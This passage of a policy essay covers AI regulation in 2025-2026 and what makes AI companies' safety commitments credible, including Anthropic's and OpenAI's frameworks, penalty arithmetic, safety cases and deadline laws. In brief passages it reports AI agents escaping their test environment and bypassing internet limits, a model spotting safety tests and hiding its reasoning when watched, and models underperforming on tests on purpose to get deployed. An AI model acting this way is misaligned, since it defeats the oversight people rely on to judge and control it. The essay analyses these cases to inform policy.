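| Ban on state laws removed, July 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Main: states must act until Congress does | Children's safety and privacy |
| Order against state laws, December 2025 | Absent | Main | Supporting | Supporting: one national framework | None |
| EU high-risk duties postponed, 2026 | Related: standards for compliance unfinished, possibly decisive | Supporting | Supporting | Absent | National authorities not ready |
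| Pacing refused, September 2026 | At most supporting | Main | Supporting | Absent | Danger exaggerated |
| Voluntary accord, September 2026 | Assumed, not argued | Supporting | Supporting | Absent | Main: companies are responsible for safety |

A promised solution to alignment did not clearly determine any of these decisions. Newsom and the European Commission both cited unfinished technical work, but they expected it to lead to better or clearer rules. In the pacing dispute, Amodei relied on future safety research more than anyone else, but he wanted to slow down.

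Nobody has published what Zuckerberg told Trump privately in May. If he made the same argument about commercial pressure that he made publicly in September, a promised solution may have helped to stop the voluntary review, even though Trump mentioned only China and unspecified objections.

### The new Congress

The November 2026 midterm elections changed who will make the next decisions. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats must win over at least four Republicans. To override a Trump veto, they would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, or 11 more senators and up to 31 more representatives.

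Polls suggest the public does not share Trump's priorities. In September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)). Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development. These people preferred the rules after hearing, at least in outline, the argument that rules slow innovation. The figures do not show how many of them expect researchers to solve alignment, or whether that expectation would change their minds.

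The election is weaker evidence of what voters want. In one exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)). But the question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity bills, water or farmland. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important issue in the backlash against the Republicans.

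The new majority has already weakened the case for overriding state laws. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws that are less strict, and to require companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Democrats generally want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Amodei also opposed broad limits on state laws in his second essay on pacing, published in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

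As of early December, members of Congress had not agreed on a bill. Leading proposals would set federal safety standards and require independent evaluations, incident reports or a way to shut systems down. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently. Wiblin expects that measures with broad support could pass despite Trump, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. He expects that a law strong enough to slow the race would need a shock at least as great as the Hugging Face attack. He wants companies to use the time gained by a slowdown to test their models and improve alignment.

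A new campaign group, Irreplaceable, is calling for a halt to all frontier AI development for a different reason. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress enough time to write good laws.

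## What would make a promise of a future solution credible?

The companies that signed the White House Accord gave no date or condition for turning their promises into law, so nobody can ever show that they broke that part of the agreement. A promised solution is just as hard to check if the person promising it doesn't say when it will arrive, how to recognise it, or what will happen if it doesn't arrive.

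A conditional commitment supplies those details. It is a promise to take a stated step, such as halting training, depending on whether a stated observable condition is met.

### The parts of a credible commitment

To be credible, a promise of a future solution needs a dated milestone, a test fixed in advance, an outside judge, an automatic consequence for failure, and a penalty larger than the gain from breaking the promise.

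Suppose a company says it will soon be able to detect AI models that secretly sabotage their users' work. It could promise to have a working method by 1 January 2028. On that date, an outside laboratory would give it 59 models trained to sabotage work, mixed with ordinary ones, and the method would have to flag all 59 while wrongly flagging very few of the others. A method that detects only 95% of sabotaging models would have less than a 5% chance of passing. If the method failed, the company would stop training stronger models until it had a method that passed, and it would pay a penalty if it trained them anyway.

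If any part is missing, the company can avoid keeping its promise. Without a date, it can keep saying the solution is coming soon. If it chooses the test afterwards, it can pick one that its method passes, and if it grades the test itself, it can be lenient. If a committee has to decide each time whether to impose the consequence, the company can lobby the committee.

AI companies usually tie their commitments to a level of capability instead of a date. The commitment then applies early if the danger comes early, but somebody has to measure the capability reliably.

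A company's willingness to accept a penalty also shows how much it believes its own forecast. Suppose a company is asked to forfeit $4 billion if it misses a milestone. If it is 90% sure of meeting the milestone, its expected loss is $400 million. If it is only 40% sure, its expected loss is $2.4 billion, and it will probably refuse. OpenAI gave its Superalignment team a four-year deadline but set no consequence for missing it, and outsiders couldn't check whether the team received its promised computing power.

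### How large does the penalty have to be?

Suppose that holding back a model would cost a company $2 billion, and that a regulator has a 50% chance of successfully penalising the company if it releases the model anyway. If *G* is the gain from breaking the promise, *p* the chance of enforcement and *F* the penalty, the company loses by breaking its promise only if

*p* × *F* > *G*

The penalty must therefore exceed $4 billion.

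California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. If a company stood to gain $2 billion by breaking its promise and the chance of enforcement were 50%, the expected penalties would match that gain only if it committed 4,000 violations.

The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $40 billion in revenue would face a maximum fine of $1.2 billion. With a 50% chance of enforcement, it would expect to pay $600 million, less than a third of its gain. The maximum fine would exceed $4 billion only for a company with revenue above about $133 billion.

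The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If enforcement took away the whole $2 billion gain, a fine of just over $2 billion would be enough. If enforcement were also 90% likely, the fine would need to exceed only about $220 million. Regulators who can act quickly and reliably therefore need much smaller fines.

Fines stop deterring a company when the prize is big enough. In this example, only a fine of more than $400 billion, ten times the company's yearly revenue, would deter a company that valued winning the AI race at $200 billion. It couldn't pay that, so a regulator would need the power to stop the training or release directly.

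### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, which became the best-known conditional commitment by an AI company. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Models at the time were at level 2. Level 3, which required stricter safeguards, was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act with some autonomy. Anthropic's announcement said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety measures. The May 2025 version still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

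Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on a promised solution. The company had not yet written the level 4 safeguards and thought they might depend on unsolved research problems. If the solution was late, the company would have to wait for it rather than carry on in the expectation that it would come.

The promise was weaker than it sounded. Anthropic judged its own models, and breaking the promise would have damaged only its reputation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote contained an escape clause. At first the clause applied only if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic’s thresholds without equivalent protection.

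Anthropic also kept changing the tests. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company stopped using tests specified in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied level 3 safeguards, it decided that level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change, and the reasons may have been good, but an outside judge would have had no fixed standard to hold the company to.

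Even so, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing the company to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and found that they set conditions for halting development, but developers could revise them. A voluntary commitment can evidently make a company work harder on safety even if it would not make the company halt development.

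### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic removed the pledge to pause from the third version of the policy. Its main reason was that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic also found that its thresholds did not give clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

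A single company could not put some of the safeguards in place on its own. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher level, because doing so could force the company to pause. A larger penalty would strengthen that reason as long as Anthropic itself decided whether a model had reached that level.

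In its policy in force since July 2026, Anthropic promises delays in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or have helped to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

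Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't commit to it.

The definition of a highly capable model has also proved hard to settle, and Anthropic revised it in April and again in July. Suppose AI research assistants keep AI progress at its usual speed when it would otherwise have slowed to half that. Under the July revision, this would not count as crossing the threshold for faster progress, because the overall pace has not risen.

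Anthropic added more public reporting in exchange. It publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that only its staff use. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls ambitious but not "hard commitments". Its chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a model is safe enough. If their decision relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and an oversight trust must also approve it.

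Williams and Freund first reacted badly to Anthropic's new policy but came to prefer it to a promise the company would not keep. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding similar reports, and that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework". Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some of them now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless.

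Anthropic says it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy before reaching the higher levels. It therefore withdrew its promise to pause before the promise became hard to keep, rather than training a model past a threshold and refusing to pause. A penalty for breaking a commitment is useless if the company can cancel the commitment first. SB 53 has a similar weakness. It requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, but lets them change a framework if they publish the new version with reasons. Anthropic also uses a separate document to comply with such laws, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy might not violate SB 53.

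### OpenAI's exception and its pauses

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its safety framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if a rival is careless. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

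OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met all four conditions. Its *Preparedness Framework* lets company leaders approve or reject the safety staff's recommendations, with a board committee overseeing the decisions. The condition about overall risk may also be easy to meet when it matters most. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make weapons, a second such model may add little to the total danger. Everyone who uses this reasoning could then lower their standards to those of the least careful company.

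In 2026 OpenAI held back more than its framework had clearly promised. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company paused part of its training that summer and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Press Trust of India reported a broader pause covering training, evaluation and tool use by OpenAI's most capable models in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

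These decisions delayed OpenAI's work and probably cost it money, which makes them better evidence of caution than a promise would be. But OpenAI chose when to stop, and said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition only OpenAI can verify. It might choose differently next time, especially if a competitor were about to overtake it.

80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI released the original Astra after outside testers said they could not tell whether it was safe. A commitment not to release a model unless testers could confirm it was safe would have stopped that release.

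OpenAI also began rewriting its framework after Astra neared the framework's critical level for hacking ability, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026). Rewriting rules after a serious incident is sensible, and the new ones may be stricter. But a company that can rewrite its rules as a model approaches a threshold can also loosen them. OpenAI's new monitoring also adds a computing overhead of about 20%, which a rival could avoid by skipping the monitoring.

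### Safety cases and outside evaluators

A company can promise to present a convincing safety case instead of promising to pass a particular test. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and counted training as part of development.

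A safety case for an AI agent might claim that the agent cannot leave its test environment. The developer would support this claim with results from outside experts who had attacked the environment, and would list the assumptions behind it, such as that staff had set up the network correctly. A reviewer could challenge each assumption. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, and a reviewer who had tested such a claim might have found the way out first.

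In September 2026, OpenAI proposed writing a safety case before training a model. This would address dangers that begin before release, but the developer could not yet test the model. It would have to argue from earlier models, forecasts of the new model's abilities, and precautions that should work even if the forecasts were wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, introduces safety cases alongside internal and board-level review. Its precautions begin with isolated environments during research, then add alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model.

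A safety case is a commitment only if somebody can reject it and the developer then has to stop. Anthropic accepts much of this reasoning. Its policy says the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough.

The permanent outside evaluators that Amodei proposed could see models that the public never uses, and might notice an incident like the Hugging Face attack sooner than OpenAI did. But they need a way to act on what they find, because if they can only report to the company's managers, the managers can still go ahead.

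Outside reviewers also need to be independent. Anthropic's policy has good criteria for this. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and their success should not depend entirely on work for AI companies. But the policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions, or when the oversight trust asks for one. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, and Anthropic does not yet promise to wait for their comments before deciding.

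Illinois will require outside audits of frontier developers from 2028. If dangerous capability arrives at the arrival model's illustrative rate of 0.3 a year, it has about a 28% chance of coming before then. The audits' effect will also depend on the standard the auditors apply. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own policy would have to approve a dangerous decision that the policy allows.

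### Stopping until someone shows it is safe

The 2023 pause letter asked developers to stop immediately. Later that year some AI safety researchers proposed a conditional pause instead, in which developers could continue until a model reached a stated level of danger. For example, they might have to stop when a model could complete most of the steps needed to copy itself and survive without human help. They could start again after showing that they had the danger under control.

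A conditional pause lets researchers study stronger models before development stops, which partly answers Belrose's objection. It may also win more support, because companies don't have to give up anything until there is evidence of danger. But 80,000 Hours points out that the dangerous model already exists by the time the pause starts. Someone could steal it, or it might try to escape.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, starts from the opposite default. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably. Developers would have to wait even if nobody had shown that a particular system was dangerous.

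The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, as Anthropic found with biological risks. Suppose that tests clearly show a model to be dangerous in 10% of cases, clearly show it to be safe in 30%, and are inconclusive in 60%. A rule that stops development only on clear evidence of danger lets it continue in 90% of cases, while a rule that requires clear evidence of safety lets it continue in 30%.

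Under the Statement, expecting a solution soon is no longer a reason to oppose the prohibition. Someone who thinks researchers will solve alignment within two years should expect the prohibition to last about two years, plus the time it takes to convince scientists and the public. But the Statement doesn't specify how many scientists must agree or how anyone would measure public support. Experts such as Dalrymple and Christiano disagree so widely about the danger that consensus could take a very long time. A government would have to define both conditions and superintelligence in law.

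| Commitment or proposal | Trigger | Test | Judge | Consequence | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to February 2026 | Level of capability | Specified in advance until October 2024 | Anthropic | Implied pause, with an escape clause | Loss of trust |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Level of capability | A strong argument for safety | Anthropic, with outside review in some cases | Delay if it has a clear lead or all its rivals are careful | Loss of trust |
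| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Level of capability | OpenAI's evaluations | OpenAI | Safeguards, which it may adjust if a rival lacks them | Loss of trust |
| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | Incidents and worrying test results | No fixed test for resuming | OpenAI | Halt until OpenAI is confident | Little, because OpenAI sets the terms |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Applies from the start | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified | Prohibition continues | Left to governments |

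### Tests that models can recognise

A fixed test is useful only if models can't cheat on it. According to 80,000 Hours, Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a safety test. When testers told it that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less. Researchers have also caught models deliberately doing badly on tests after the models worked out that a high score would keep developers from deploying them.

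A commitment can allow for this by making the developer responsible for producing a usable test. If the judge can't tell whether good behaviour is genuine, the model has not passed. The judge could also examine the model's internal activity, as Leike's team did, and keep some of the tests secret from the developer. These measures would make cheating harder but not impossible. They could also delay a safe model for a long time if nobody knew how to show it was safe.

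### Thresholds that companies can move

Anthropic's changes show why a company shouldn't be free to revise its own thresholds, but also why those thresholds shouldn't be permanent, since a test from 2023 may be useless for a model built in 2027. One solution is to let the company tighten a threshold at any time but require an outside body's approval to loosen it. That body could also replace outdated tests, provided it chose the new ones before anyone knew how the next model would score.

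This would not stop a company from leaving a voluntary scheme altogether. The company could instead sign a contract requiring, say, two years' notice before it withdrew. A law would be harder to escape, though a legislature could still weaken it.

### Rivals who have made no promise

A commitment by one company can't stop a rival. Two companies could each promise to slow down if the other did, but each would need to know what the other was doing. Evaluators working inside both companies could tell each one when the other had slowed down, without revealing the other's technical secrets. This would make it harder for either company to use ambiguous evidence as an excuse not to slow down.

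A law can commit every company it covers at once. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that companies may benefit from this, using a mathematical model in which one company builds a general-purpose AI and another adapts it for a particular use.

Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product earns each company $1 million, and adding *x* units costs a company *x*² million dollars. Without a rule, each company adds half a unit, because it pays the full cost of its work but shares the income with the other. The product has one unit of safety, and each company makes $750,000. Suppose a rule then requires the first company to add at least 0.6 units and the finished product to have 1.2. The second company also has to add 0.6, and each company makes $840,000 because it can rely on the other to do more.

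A weaker rule can make the product less safe than it would be with no rule. For example, if the law requires only that the finished product have 0.9 units, the first company earns more by adding nothing and leaving the second to add all 0.9. Laufer and colleagues assume that a safer product earns more money, which may not be true of protection against rare catastrophes. Their result is still a reason not to regulate the businesses that use AI while leaving frontier developers unregulated.

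A national law doesn't bind companies in other countries. A government could make the strictest parts of its law depend on what other countries do, but it would need a reliable way to check what they are doing. Waiting for every country to agree would also give the least cooperative one a veto.

### Laws that apply if the solution is late

A legislature that expects a technical solution could now pass a law that takes effect only if the solution fails to arrive. For example, the law could prohibit training models above a certain capability starting in January 2029, unless an independent body had certified a method for controlling them by then.

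The United States has done something similar with hazardous waste. In 1984 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency until May 1990 to set treatment standards for a long list of wastes. If the agency missed the deadline, the law would ban companies from disposing of any waste on the list that still had no standard on land. The agency issued the last standards that month. But engineers already knew how to treat many of those wastes, while nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence. A similar deadline for AI might therefore lead to a long prohibition. Legislators could limit that risk by requiring a new vote after a few years.

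Legislators could also repeal the law before it took effect, and companies would probably lobby them to do so. But they would have to vote openly to remove the protection. Opponents of a rule can currently win by blocking a bill, but under a law with a deadline they would have to pass one of their own.
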